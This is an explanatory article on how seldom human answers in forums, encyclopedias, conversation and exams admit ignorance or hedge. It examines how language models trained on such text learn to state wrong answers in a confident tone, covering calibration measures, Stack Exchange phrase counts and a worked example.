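# How rarely human answers say "I don't know", and the confident answering language models learn from them

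## What do abstaining, hedging and calibration mean?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on very large collections of human writing, including forum answers, encyclopedia articles and worked solutions to exam problems. The people who write such texts seldom say that they don't know something. Language models often give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. Researchers in machine learning and linguistics have asked how much of this tone comes from how rarely the training text admits ignorance, and how much comes from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their work uses terms from both fields.

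### Four answers to one question

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" (the answer is Nouakchott) to illustrate three ways a model can word its reply. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement, with no wording about how sure the speaker is. "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" contains a strengthener, wording that stresses certainty. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" contains a hedge, wording that weakens the claim. Some papers, including Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), call a hedge a "weakener". A model can also abstain by replying "I don't know", which means it declines to answer because it does not know the answer.

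A hedged answer can be wrong, but the person who asked can still use it, whereas an abstention avoids error by giving no answer. The words "I don't know" can appear in both. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) tested how fifty different openings affect a model's answers, including "I don't know maybe it's". They classed it as a weakener, which is reasonable because an answer follows. Anyone who counts abstentions by searching for "I don't know" therefore has to check what comes after it. A refusal for reasons other than ignorance, such as when an assistant declines to explain how to make a weapon, is not abstention in this sense.

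Of the four, only the plain statement contains no claim about confidence, yet readers interpret it as confident roughly as readily as they do a strengthener.

### What linguists distinguish

Strengtheners and hedges are both epistemic markers, wording that shows how sure the speaker is or where the information came from. Research on hedges began with a different question, how a sentence can be true to a degree, which Lakoff (1973) took up in *Hedges*. A robin is plainly a bird, a penguin less so and a bat hardly at all, and a phrase like "sort of" picks out part of that scale. Lakoff judged "a chicken is sort of a bird" to be true or close to it, but "a robin is sort of a bird" to be false, because a robin is unquestionably a bird. He defined hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", which is broader than the usual sense today and includes "very" as well as "sort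 of". Late in the paper, he credited the linguist Robin Lakoff with observing that "I think that Harry is coming" is a hedged assertion, where the hedge expresses the speaker's doubt rather than the fuzziness of a category.

In *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) studied how physicians in a large pediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another. They divided hedges into approximators, which change the content of a claim ("His feet were sort of blue"), and shields, which only lower the speaker's commitment to it ("I think his feet were blue"). The linguist Skelton objected that this division "seems to be sustainable only in the abstract", and a survey of the field in *Hedging*, from the German university Viadrina, supports his objection. The problem mostly disappears when the answer to a question is a single name, since Nouakchott can't be "sort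 of" the capital of Mauritania. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto left approximators out of their experiments for this reason, and in research on question answering "hedge" nearly always means a shield such as "I think", "perhaps" or "it could be".

Their typology has two kinds of strengthener, which express certainty. Boosters, such as "undoubtedly" or "I'm certain", assert that the speaker is sure. Factive verbs, such as "know" and "realize", presuppose that what follows is true. "She believes that Madrid is the capital of France" reports a mistake, but "she realizes that Madrid is the capital of France" sounds wrong, because people can only realize what is true. An answer that begins "We realize it's" therefore presupposes that the city it goes on to name is correct.

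Source markers, which linguists call evidentials, can weaken or strengthen a statement. Zhou and colleagues coded "Wikipedia says it's" as a weakener and "Wikipedia confirms it's" as a strengthener, but another coder might well have counted "Wikipedia says it's" as a strengthener too. Of their fifty openings, they coded 31 as weakeners, 18 as strengtheners, and the bare "It's" as a plain statement. Published counts of hedges depend on such choices, and two studies may report different rates simply because they used different lists.

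Writers also use markers for more than showing how sure they are. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, examined 240 research articles from eight disciplines and interviewed researchers about how they write. He found that hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" convey modesty and respect for colleagues as well as doubt, and that boosters such as "clearly" and "obviously" build solidarity with readers. One sociologist told him, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say". The wording is therefore an imperfect guide to what the writer knows, and a model that learns from it learns these other uses too.

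### How a language model comes to produce an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability, called the token probability, for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "The capital of Mauritania is", a model might give 0.6 to "Nouakchott" and 0.2 to "Nouadhibou", another large Mauritanian city, and spread the remaining 0.2 over thousands of other tokens. (The figures are invented, and a real model would split such names into several tokens and multiply their probabilities.) The program picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training runs the same calculation on existing text, where the next token is known. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to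 the actual next token. With natural logarithms the penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, and training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates a standard result that the expected penalty is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true probabilities in the data. If 60 of every 100 texts with a certain opening continue with "Nouakchott", the best probability for the model to give it is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model to match how often people write something, regardless of whether it is true.

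A base model is a language model that has had only this training. Its training text, called the pretraining data, contains billions of words or far more. One widely used public collection, the Pile, includes posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer, a second question or the rest of a quiz page. Researchers therefore write prompts that make an answer the likely continuation. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto put the question after "Q:" and let GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, continue after "A:". To test a marker such as "I think", they wrote it into the prompt as the start of the answer, so that the model had to complete "I think it's". Because a base model has learned only from its pretraining data, it is the natural place to look for the direct effect of human writing habits.

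Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers usually start by training the model on example requests paired with good replies, where it still predicts the next token. Many then use human preferences. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, a second model called the reward model learns from these choices to score any answer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Other rewards need no human judge, for instance when a program checks the final result of a mathematics problem. All these steps change the base model's token probabilities. Afterwards, the probability that an answer starts with "I think" depends on what the example writers wrote, what the raters chose and what the automatic checks rewarded, as well as on how often people open that way.

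### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Confidence here means a number between 0 and 1 that goes with each answer. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers at 0.8 confidence, one expects 80 to be right. No finite test can check this for every value of *p*, so researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, usually of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), and compare confidence with accuracy inside each. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

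$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The $n$ answers are divided into $M$ groups. Group $m$ has $|B_m|$ answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The best possible calibration error is zero.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.8 confidence and 60 of them are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.2, and since there is only one group, the expected calibration error is also 0.2. If the test also includes 300 answers at 0.95 confidence, 285 of them right, that second group has no gap. The error over all 400 answers drops to 100/400 × 0.2 = 0.05, although the model is as overconfident as before on the first 100. The expected calibration error can therefore be low even when a small group of answers has a large gap.

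The formula also ignores the direction of the gap, a limitation that *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) explains. If the 100 answers at 0.8 confidence, 60 of them right, are combined with another 100 at 0.6 confidence, 80 of them right, the first group is overconfident and the second is underconfident by the same amount. The expected calibration error is 0.2 even though average confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.7, so the error alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident.

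Good calibration also does not require knowledge. A program that guesses at random among four choices, always with 0.25 confidence, is right a quarter of the time and is therefore perfectly calibrated. Conversely, a more accurate model can be poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image-recognition network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016, and found that the larger one was more accurate but that its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They reported this as a general fault of modern networks, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some newer families of image models were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

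### Two places to read a model's confidence

A language model's confidence can be found in its token probabilities and in its wording. The token probabilities give the probability the model assigns to "Nouakchott" as the answer, which in base models is often close to the real chance of being right. Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states in its answer, either in words ("I'm fairly sure") or as a number ("90%"). A stated number can go straight into the formula above, but "I think" corresponds to no fixed probability. For wording of that kind, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use linguistic calibration, the match between a model's accuracy and its epistemic markers as readers understand them. By that standard, strengtheners should go with right answers and hedges with wrong ones.

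Next-token prediction doesn't force the confidence of a model's wording to match the probability it gives its answer. In a base model, the probability of the token "maybe" depends on how often writers put "maybe" at that point, while the probability of "Nouakchott" a moment later depends on which name they write there. A model can give its answer a probability of only 0.3 and still open with "It's", because almost every text of that kind opens that way. Someone using a chat assistant normally sees the wording but not the probabilities.

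Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto found mismatches between GPT-3's expressed confidence and its accuracy, both when they supplied the wording and when the model chose it. When they wrote "I'm 90% sure it's" into the prompt, GPT-3 completed the sentence with the right answer to trivia questions 57% of the time, 33 percentage points below the stated confidence. They also tried to teach the model to choose its own wording by showing it 48 solved examples in which a strengthener, a phrase like "I'm sure", followed the answer only if the model's own probability for the right answer was above 0.5. On 100 new questions, the model did only a little better than random guessing at adding the phrase where its probability called for it, and its accuracy was about 79% with or without the phrase. Hedges worked somewhat better, with accuracy of 74% when the model added one and 83% when it did not. This was a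 small test on a model that is now several generations old. GPT-3's wording was related to its probabilities, however, which were more concentrated on a few candidate tokens when it wrote a strengthener and more spread out when it wrote a hedge.

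## How often do human answers admit ignorance or hedge?

Researchers have counted hedges and expressions of certainty in forum posts, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and conversation. Most looked for wording such as "I think" or "may" rather than "I don't know", so their counts give less evidence of how often people admit ignorance. The figures only partly support the idea that people write answers in a confident tone. Writers of forum answers seldom indicate how sure they are, but when they do, they hedge about four times as often as they stress certainty.

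### Forum answers

The largest count comes from *Navigating the Grey Area*, in which Zhou and colleagues searched the Stack Exchange posts in the Pile for five hedges ("I think", "it could be", "it might be", "maybe it's" and "it should be") and seven strengtheners ("I know", "I'm sure", "I am sure", "I'm certain", "I am certain", "it must be" and "evidently it's"). Answers contained 436 hedges and 104 strengtheners per million words, while questions contained 222 hedges and 280 strengtheners. The researchers were surprised that people asking for help used more certain wording than the people helping them.

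| Phrases | Questions, per million words | Answers, per million words | Questions, per 1,000 posts | Answers, per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 162 | 303 | 38 | 44 |
| Four other hedges | 60 | 134 | 14 | 20 |
| All five hedges | 222 | 436 | 51 | 64 |
| "I know" | 245 | 69 | 57 | 10 |
| Six other strengtheners | 34 | 35 | 8 | 5 |
| All seven strengtheners | 280 | 104 | 65 | 15 |

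(Rounding means that some columns don't add up exactly. The 44 for "I think" is the number of occurrences divided by the number of answers that the totals imply. The published figure of 52 does not fit those totals.)

There is one hedge for every 16 answers and one strengthener for every 66. Some answers contain more than one of the twelve phrases, so at least 92% of answers contain none of them. The same totals imply that an answer averages just under 150 words and a question about 230. Answers contain twice as many hedges per million words as questions do, but only a quarter more per post, because questions are longer.

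"I think" makes up 69% of the hedges in answers, and "I know" makes up 88% of the strengtheners in questions. Without "I know", strengtheners are equally common in questions and answers, at about 35 per million words. The finding that askers sound more certain therefore depends on one phrase, which doesn't always express certainty. People often write "I know" in a question to say what they already understand before asking about what they don't. A plain search for "I know" also finds "as far as I know", which is a hedge.

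Other phrases on the list are ambiguous too. In a technical answer, "it should be" may express a guess or tell the reader what to type, and "it must be" may express a confident conclusion or state a requirement. Without the four ambiguous phrases ("I think", "I know", "it should be" and "it must be"), answers contain 65 hedges and 20 strengtheners per million words, while questions contain about 26 hedges and 27 strengtheners. The main result for answers holds, since their writers still hedge about three times as often as they stress certainty. But these clearer hedges are rare, appearing roughly once in every 105 answers.

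Zhou and colleagues also read samples of posts containing "I think" and "I'm sure" by hand, apparently 100 for each phrase. In 25 of the sampled answers, "I think" introduced a polite instruction or correction, as in "I think you meant to write...". Someone who writes that may have no doubt at all. If a quarter of the "I think"s in answers are of this kind, the rate of real hedges falls from 436 to about 360 per million words, still more than three times the rate of strengtheners. In questions, writers often used "I'm sure" to admit ignorance or to show that they belonged to the group. They did so in 34 of the sampled posts, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", written by someone who can't find the error. In another 22 posts, the phrase helped to narrow down where a problem lay.

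The number of hedges in people's answers is an unreliable measure of how often they are in doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people hedged more when they addressed someone of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher. It also reports that people use and understand the word "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. So even when a hedge expresses doubt, a reader learns little about how strong the doubt is.

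Percentages in forum posts are not much more literal. Zhou and colleagues took 50 uses of "100%" from questions and 50 from answers, excluding computer code. Of the 100, 44 included a negation, and half of those expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure" (14 in questions and 8 in answers). Only three writers claimed complete certainty. In a wider search of the Pile, they found that percentages cluster at 50, 95 and 100, and suggested that this may be partly due to scientific phrases such as "95% confidence interval". Writers probably used few of these numbers to say how sure they were of an answer. According to Ulmer and colleagues, speakers tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words, while listeners tend to prefer numbers.

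The Stack Exchange count also omits many common hedges, including "probably", "perhaps", "I believe" and "I'm not sure", so the true share of hedged answers must be higher than one in 16. Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the hedged answers were wrong more often than the others, so their figures don't show whether people hedge when they should.

### Encyclopedias and scientific articles

Human annotators can recognize many more kinds of hedges than a search for a few phrases can. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition for programs that separate factual from uncertain sentences, which required a large set of hand-labelled text. Two linguists independently marked the uncertain wording in biomedical articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, and a chief annotator settled their disagreements. A sentence counted as uncertain if it contained any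 marked word or phrase.

| Text | Sentences | Marked uncertain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical articles, test set | 5,003 | 790 | 16% |
| Wikipedia, training set | 11,111 | 2,484 | 22% |
| Wikipedia, test set | 9,634 | 2,234 | 23% |

The 22% reflects the mix of paragraphs the organizers chose, so the share of hedged sentences in ordinary Wikipedia articles could be quite different. The organizers began with 5,874 paragraphs that Wikipedia's editors had tagged for "weasel words", vague wording that suggests a claim without supporting it, such as "some people claim". They annotated 438 of these, chosen at random, and listed the most frequent vague phrases. Then they collected more paragraphs, some because they contained those phrases and others because they didn't, which gave the competing programs plenty of examples of both kinds.

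The Wikipedia labels also cover more than the word "uncertain" suggests, so a sentence marked uncertain may sound very confident. Besides "possibly" and "perhaps", the annotators could mark superlatives ("one of the largest"), vague quantities ("numerous", "most") and strengtheners such as "clearly" and "obviously". The Wikipedia guidelines list "It is known" as a typical sign of unsupported wording, whereas Zhou and colleagues coded "It is known that it's" as a strengthener. Both decisions make sense, because an encyclopedia editor needs to know who knows it, while a researcher studying confidence is interested in how sure the sentence sounds.

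The biomedical figure is closer to a natural rate, because the organizers chose articles by journal and topic rather than by wording. But it rests on only 15 articles, from bioinformatics, fruit-fly research and research on human blood cells. Typical cues in these texts included "may", "suggest", "appear" and "likely", and sometimes "or" when it left open which of two things was true. A marked sentence can also contain firm information. One example in the guidelines, "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", states the thickening as fact and hedges only the diagnosis.

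The biomedical and Stack Exchange studies don't show whether biologists or forum users hedge more, because their methods for counting hedges differ. Assuming an average of 25 words per sentence, 16% of sentences in the biomedical articles is about 6,300 uncertain sentences per million words, or 14 times the rate of hedges in Stack Exchange answers. Most of this gap could come from the method. For example, the phrase "this might help" contains a typical cue from the biomedical guidelines but none of the five hedges that Zhou and colleagues searched for.

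Scientific articles contain admissions of ignorance, but rarely in the words "I don't know". Farkas and colleagues quote a sentence in which "it remains to be determined" whether a treatment would affect a certain molecule in rheumatoid arthritis, meaning that nobody knows yet. A model could learn from such sentences that a whole field has yet to answer some questions, but they don't show a writer lacking an answer that other people have.

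### "I don't know" in conversation and academic prose

Biber (2009), in *A corpus-driven approach to formulaic language in English*, compared 4.5 million words of American conversation with 5.3 million words of research articles and academic books. He looked for four-word sequences that occurred about ten times or more per million words and in at least five different texts. The most frequent pattern in conversation was "I don't know" with a word that varies before or after it, at 1,349 occurrences per million words. The next most frequent, "a lot of", had 435. At 150 words a minute, that would be one "I don't know" every five minutes.

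| Sequence in conversation | Per million words |
|---|---|
| "I don't know if" | 162 |
| "I don't know what" | 145 |
| "I don't know how" | 80 |
| "I don't know why" | 51 |
| "I don't know where" | 35 |
| "I don't know that" | 19 |
| "I don't know whether" | 18 |

These seven continuations cover 38% of the total. Most of those with "what", "how", "why" and "where" probably introduce something the speaker doesn't know. "I don't know if" can do the same, but it can also soften a claim, much as "I'm not sure that" does. The other 62% either end there or continue in ways too rare to make the list. The clearest case of abstention is an "I don't know" that makes up a speaker's whole turn, which is also the case a list of four-word sequences is least able to show.

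Biber's list for academic prose contains no sequence with "I don't know". The phrase could still occur there with many different continuations, each below the threshold of about ten occurrences per million words. Academic writers also build sentences differently. Half of the most common four-word sequences in conversation begin with a pronoun and a verb, as in "I don't know why", while most of those in academic prose are parts of noun or prepositional phrases, such as "the nature of the". Writers who rarely start a sentence with "I" will rarely write "I don't know", even when they admit ignorance in other words.

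Academic writers do have set phrases for other degrees of confidence. In Biber's academic texts, "it is possible that" occurs 24 times per million words, about as often as "it is clear that", at 23, and "is likely to be" occurs 31 times. These few phrases are not a full count of hedges and strengtheners, but they show that writing without "I don't know" can still contain hedges. Annotators who looked for hedges of every kind in the biomedical articles found one in about every sixth sentence.

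Biber and Barbieri (2007), in *Lexical bundles in university spoken and written registers*, studied speech and writing about the same academic subjects at American universities, including lessons, study groups, teachers' office hours and textbooks. In study groups, almost half of the recurring phrases that expressed an attitude or assessment dealt with how sure the speaker was, and people usually used them to hedge rather than to assert certainty. In some of the examples, speakers plainly admitted ignorance. One student said, "I don't know how to define any of that", and another did not know what kind of aggression an example illustrated. During office hours, a teacher told a student, "I don't know if it's being offered right now." The office-hours sample is small, at 50,400 words, and Biber and Barbieri give no separate rates for these phrases.

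In the textbooks, they found few recurring phrases of any kind. They attribute this to the textbooks' purpose of conveying information, rather than to their being written. Course syllabi and assignments are also written, yet they had a greater variety of recurring phrases than any of the spoken settings. If the same holds for admissions of ignorance, the kind of writing should matter more than the difference between speech and writing. Ulmer and colleagues counted epistemic markers in several text collections and similarly found that their frequency varied strongly by domain.

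If people wrote "I don't know" on Stack Exchange as often as Americans say it in conversation, it would appear about once in every five answers of average length. All five hedges that Zhou and colleagues counted, combined, appear only a third as often as that. The comparison is rough, because most conversation isn't questions and answers, and people say "I don't know" about their plans and feelings as well as about facts. Still, the phrase would be common in the training data of a model that learned to answer from ordinary conversation.

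### Abstention in training data

None of these studies measured how often people answer "I don't know" in writing. Such answers are plausibly rare, given how seldom forum writers use even the clearer hedges and what Biber found in academic prose, but this evidence is indirect. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, calls the effect of pretraining on "refusal-aware data", or text in which someone declines to answer, "not well-studied". It recommends examining how such text is distributed in pretraining collections.

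The same question applies to the example answers that developers use in post-training. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced abstention in four models back to individual examples of this kind. They too call the way training data shapes abstention "underexplored", and they don't report how many of the examples abstain. Two examples they print show that such answers can treat questions without a good answer very differently. One asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply declines because she is fictional. The other asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", but the reply describes similarities in atmosphere and theme.

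None of the studies described here covers worked exam solutions either. The closest material is Biber and Barbieri's collection of 87 textbooks, but they give no rate of "I don't know" for it. Published solutions probably contain very few abstentions, because the person writing a solution normally has one, but this is an inference. Abstentions may be more common on question pages in online shops. Some shops email a customer's question to earlier buyers, who may reply "I don't know" where a forum reader would not reply at all. If such replies are common, abstention is rare only in some kinds of written answers.

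A useful count of answers that admit ignorance would search only answers, because searching a whole pretraining collection for "I don't know" would also find questions ("I don't know how to fix this") and dialogue in novels. It would include other wordings, such as "no idea" and "I can't help with this one", leave out answers that go on to make a guess, and divide by the number of answers rather than the number of words. It would still miss everyone who read a question, did not know the answer and wrote nothing.

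## Why do people who do not know the answer leave so little text?

People who don't know an answer usually have no reason to write anything, and the few who write "I don't know" seldom leave a lasting record. On a forum, other users can delete the post. Encyclopedias don't include such replies, and a published exam solution comes from someone who had the answer. Unanswered questions, facts missing from articles and blanks on answer sheets still show ignorance, but none of them contains the words "I don't know".

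### Forums

Nobody on a forum has to answer a question. In the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 68% of respondents said they rarely or never took part in questions and answers, even by voting or commenting. People who fill in a site's survey are probably more active than its average visitor, so the real share of silent readers is likely higher.

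Asaduzzaman, Mashiyat and colleagues (2013), in *Answering Questions about Unanswered Questions of Stack Overflow*, counted about 260,000 questions from Stack Overflow's first four years that had gone at least a month without an answer. These questions averaged 139 views each, or roughly 36 million views without an answer. The whole site had 6.8 million answers at the time. Some views must have come from askers checking back, but if only one view in ten had led to a reply of "I don't know", the site would have had one such reply for every two real answers.

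Anyone who did post "I don't know" as an answer would probably have it deleted. Stack Overflow's help page *Why and how are some answers deleted?* allows the removal of posts that don't fundamentally answer the question. Its examples include "me too!" replies and anything that is "not even a partial answer". The examples don't mention "I don't know", but a post that says only that does not answer the question.

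Removing a non-answer takes little effort, according to the guide to deletion on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss how the network runs. A reader flags the post as "not an answer", which can send it to a review queue. If its score is zero or lower, it is deleted once four reviewers on Stack Overflow, or six on other sites, recommend deletion. A single moderator can also delete it. Users who lose several posts this way, and have few popular ones, risk a ban on posting answers.

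The guide advises users to vote wrong answers down but not to delete them, so a confident mistake can stay on the page even though an honest "I don't know" is deleted. The network's public data dumps also leave out deleted posts, so any text collection built from a dump made after the deletion will lack them too.

The rule affects hedges much less, because an answer like "I'm not sure, but try restarting the server" is at least a partial answer and can stay. Deleting non-answers therefore helps explain why abstentions are rare on Stack Exchange, but not why hedges are rare there too. A likelier reason is that most people who choose to answer believe they know.

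### What an unanswered question shows

If the people who don't know stay silent, their ignorance should show up as questions without answers. How many there are depends on the definition. Stack Overflow's 2010 blog post *The Horror of No Answer* counts a question as unanswered if it has no upvoted answer, even if it has several answers without upvotes. *Characterization and Prediction of Questions without Accepted Answers on Stack Overflow* (2021) instead counts questions without an accepted answer, meaning one that the asker has marked as solving the problem. By August 2019, 8.6 million of the site's 18 million questions had no accepted answer, but 6.6 million of those did have answers. Only about 2 million, or 11% of all questions, had none.

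The share of Stack Overflow questions with no answer has risen. In 2010 the site counted 64,000 unanswered questions more than 30 days old, about 6% of the total. Asaduzzaman and colleagues put the share at 7.5% in 2012, and Otoda, Kanda and colleagues (2025), in *SBOM Challenges for Developers*, put it at 27.6% for questions from 2021 to about September 2023. These figures exaggerate the increase because the earlier ones cover every question since the site opened, including those from its first years, when nearly all questions got answers.

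*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (Abdelaziz, 2026) gives more recent figures for a smaller site in the network, which covers the blockchain platform Ethereum. It examined all 54,637 of the site's questions from 2016 to 2025. The share that never got an answer was 12.5% for 2016, 20.2% for 2024 and 31.0% for 2025, although 2025 had only 873 questions. Part of the jump in 2025 may have occurred because many of that year's questions were too new to be deleted automatically when Abdelaziz collected the data. Stack Exchange's software removes unanswered questions after a year if they have a score of zero, few views and almost no comments, so the figures for earlier years are probably too low.

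A question can go unanswered even when some of its readers know the answer. Asaduzzaman and colleagues read 400 unanswered questions, 100 from each of the four years, and assigned each one a single main reason for going unanswered.

| Main reason for no answer | Share of the 400 questions |
|---|---|
| No expert took it up | 21.75% |
| Too short, unclear or hard to follow | 17% |
| Duplicate of an earlier question | 12% |
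| Impatient, absent or rude asker | 11.75% |
| Too hard, too specific or too time-consuming | 9% |

Only the reasons in the first and last rows, about 31% together, have much to do with what readers knew. Even that share is uncertain, because the researchers often traced the lack of an expert to wrong topic tags, so people who could have answered may never have seen the question. Less common reasons included homework questions, which users may leave alone even when they know the answer, and faults that nobody else could reproduce.

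Some of these questions also had answers in the comments. *How Do I Refactor This?* (2021) reports the same for questions about restructuring code. Two of the researchers read 259 questions that had no answer and found that most had comments, typically a short suggestion with a link. Counting only answers would miss these replies.

Abdelaziz's figures also suggest that many questions go unanswered for reasons that have little to do with what readers know. Askers with a reputation score between 10 and 100 got no answer to 22% of their questions, compared with 11% for those with 10,000 or more. Experienced users are unlikely to ask easier questions, so the gap probably comes from how clearly askers write or how much attention they attract.

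Finding questions that nobody can answer takes a lot of filtering. *UQ* (2025) describes a set of unsolved questions for testing language models, selected from millions of unanswered Stack Exchange posts. Its makers kept only questions that were at least two years old, had no answers, and had plenty of views and upvotes. On large sites they took only the top tenth by votes. A language model and human experts then checked the remaining candidates.

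Not knowing the answer may be a more common reason for silence now than it was in 2012. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to grade the difficulty of Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python. The share graded as advanced rose from 15% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 53.8% three years later, apparently because people now take easier questions to chatbots. The study did not measure how many of the questions went unanswered.

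### Encyclopedias

A Wikipedia editor who vaguely remembers that a bridge opened in 1840 can't write "I think it opened in 1840". Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, anyone who adds a statement that has been challenged, or is likely to be, must cite a reliable source that directly supports it. Other editors may remove the statement if it lacks that citation. The editor can therefore find a source and write "The bridge opened in 1840", or leave the date out, and in both cases the article doesn't show the editor's doubt.

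Editors can't get around the policy by writing "It is thought that the bridge opened in 1840", because Wikipedia's editors count "it is thought" among the weasel words. An editor can name who holds the view or delete the claim. A hedge can stay if it comes from the source, for example if a historian wrote that the bridge "probably" opened in 1840. Wikipedia can therefore contain many hedges even though its editors aren't allowed to express their own doubts.

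Editors do have one way to show doubt about a statement, the tag "citation needed". Unlike a hedge, it can come from someone other than the writer, and the sentence itself still reads as plain fact. Once someone finds a source, editors remove the tag and leave the statement as it was.

When no source gives the date a bridge opened, the article about it normally leaves the date out. A reader can't tell whether nobody knows the date or no editor has looked it up. A missing sentence is even harder to notice than an unanswered question, which at least shows that somebody wanted to know.

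The exception is ignorance that a source has documented. The book *Meanderings of Memory* was published in London in 1852 under the name Nightlark, probably a pseudonym. The *Oxford English Dictionary* cites it as a first or early source for more than 50 entries, but its current editors have been unable to find a copy, and in 2013 they announced their search. An encyclopedia can call the book lost because the editors have said they can't find it. Like the open questions in scientific articles, such passages report the ignorance of experts rather than the writer's own.

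### Exams

Some students in an exam don't know the answer, but schools seldom publish students' answer sheets. What students do when they don't know also depends on how the exam is scored.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A student who has a probability $p$ of being right can expect an answer to earn

$$E = p - c\,(1 - p)$$

which is better than a blank whenever $p$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$. On a question with four options, a student with no idea has $p = 1/4$. If wrong answers cost nothing, as on many tests for language models, a guess earns a quarter of a point on average, so a student who wants the highest score should never leave a blank. If a wrong answer costs a third of a point, the expected value is 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0, and the student gains nothing on average by guessing.

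| Options the student can't rule out | Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1/3 point | Penalty of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 25% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Three | 33% | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| Two | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

(The last three columns give the expected points for a guess. A blank always earns zero.)

If a wrong answer loses a third of a point, a student who can rule out even one option should still guess. Blanks then come mainly from students who know nothing useful about the question, and a student who is torn between two options leaves no sign of doubt. If a wrong answer loses a full point, a student should answer only when they are more likely to be right than wrong.

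Examiners introduce penalties for wrong answers because lucky guesses add noise to scores, as the economics site VoxEU explains. But a penalty can only reduce this noise if it persuades some students to leave blanks. Suppose every student answers all 40 questions on a test, and each wrong answer loses a third of a point. A student with $R$ right answers then scores $R - (40 - R)/3 = (4R - 40)/3$, which increases with $R$, so the ranking is the same as without the penalty.

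In practice, people do leave some questions blank when wrong answers are penalized. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* describes an experiment with practice questions from the SAT II history test, an American exam for college applicants. When there was no penalty for wrong answers, every participant answered every question, so the answer sheets did not directly show which answers were guesses. When there was a penalty, some participants skipped questions, and women skipped significantly more than men. The women knew as much as the men and were just as confident, and differences in willingness to take risks explained less than half of the gap.

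The number of blanks is therefore a poor measure of how much a group of students doesn't know, since equally knowledgeable students can skip different numbers of questions. This difference can also affect scores on real exams. In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found that removing the penalty for wrong answers from Chile's national college entry exam narrowed the gap between men's and women's scores among highly talented students.

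## What does a model learn from imitating these answers?

A base model learns how people word an answer once they have decided to post one. How often it hedges or says "I don't know" therefore depends on how often those people did, which was rarely, because they mostly knew what they were writing about. When the model has less information than they had, it gives wrong answers in the same confident tone.

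### A worked example

Suppose a forum has 50 questions, each asking for the mayor of a different small town, and each with one posted answer. Of these answers, 45 are "It's" and a name, all correct, and the other 5 begin with "I think it's". Suppose also that 95% of the people who read the questions didn't know the answer and wrote nothing, so none of the 50 answers is "I don't know". A model trained on these answers should give that reply a probability close to zero.

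Now suppose someone asks the model who the mayor of another town is, and the training text never names that mayor. The model can narrow the answer down to the ten members of the town council but can't tell which one is mayor, so it gives each name a probability of 0.1. It has also learned that 90% of answers to such questions open plainly, and nothing in the new question suggests a different rate.

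| Answer | Authors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and right | 90% | 9% |
| Plain and wrong | 0% | 81% |
| Hedged, right or wrong | 10% | 10% |

The model's probability for the name is perfectly calibrated, because it gives each name 0.1 and is right 10% of the time, but its wording is overconfident. It states the name as plainly as these authors did, and their plain statements were always right. If a reader takes "It's" to mean 90% confidence, that confidence exceeds the model's accuracy by 80 percentage points.

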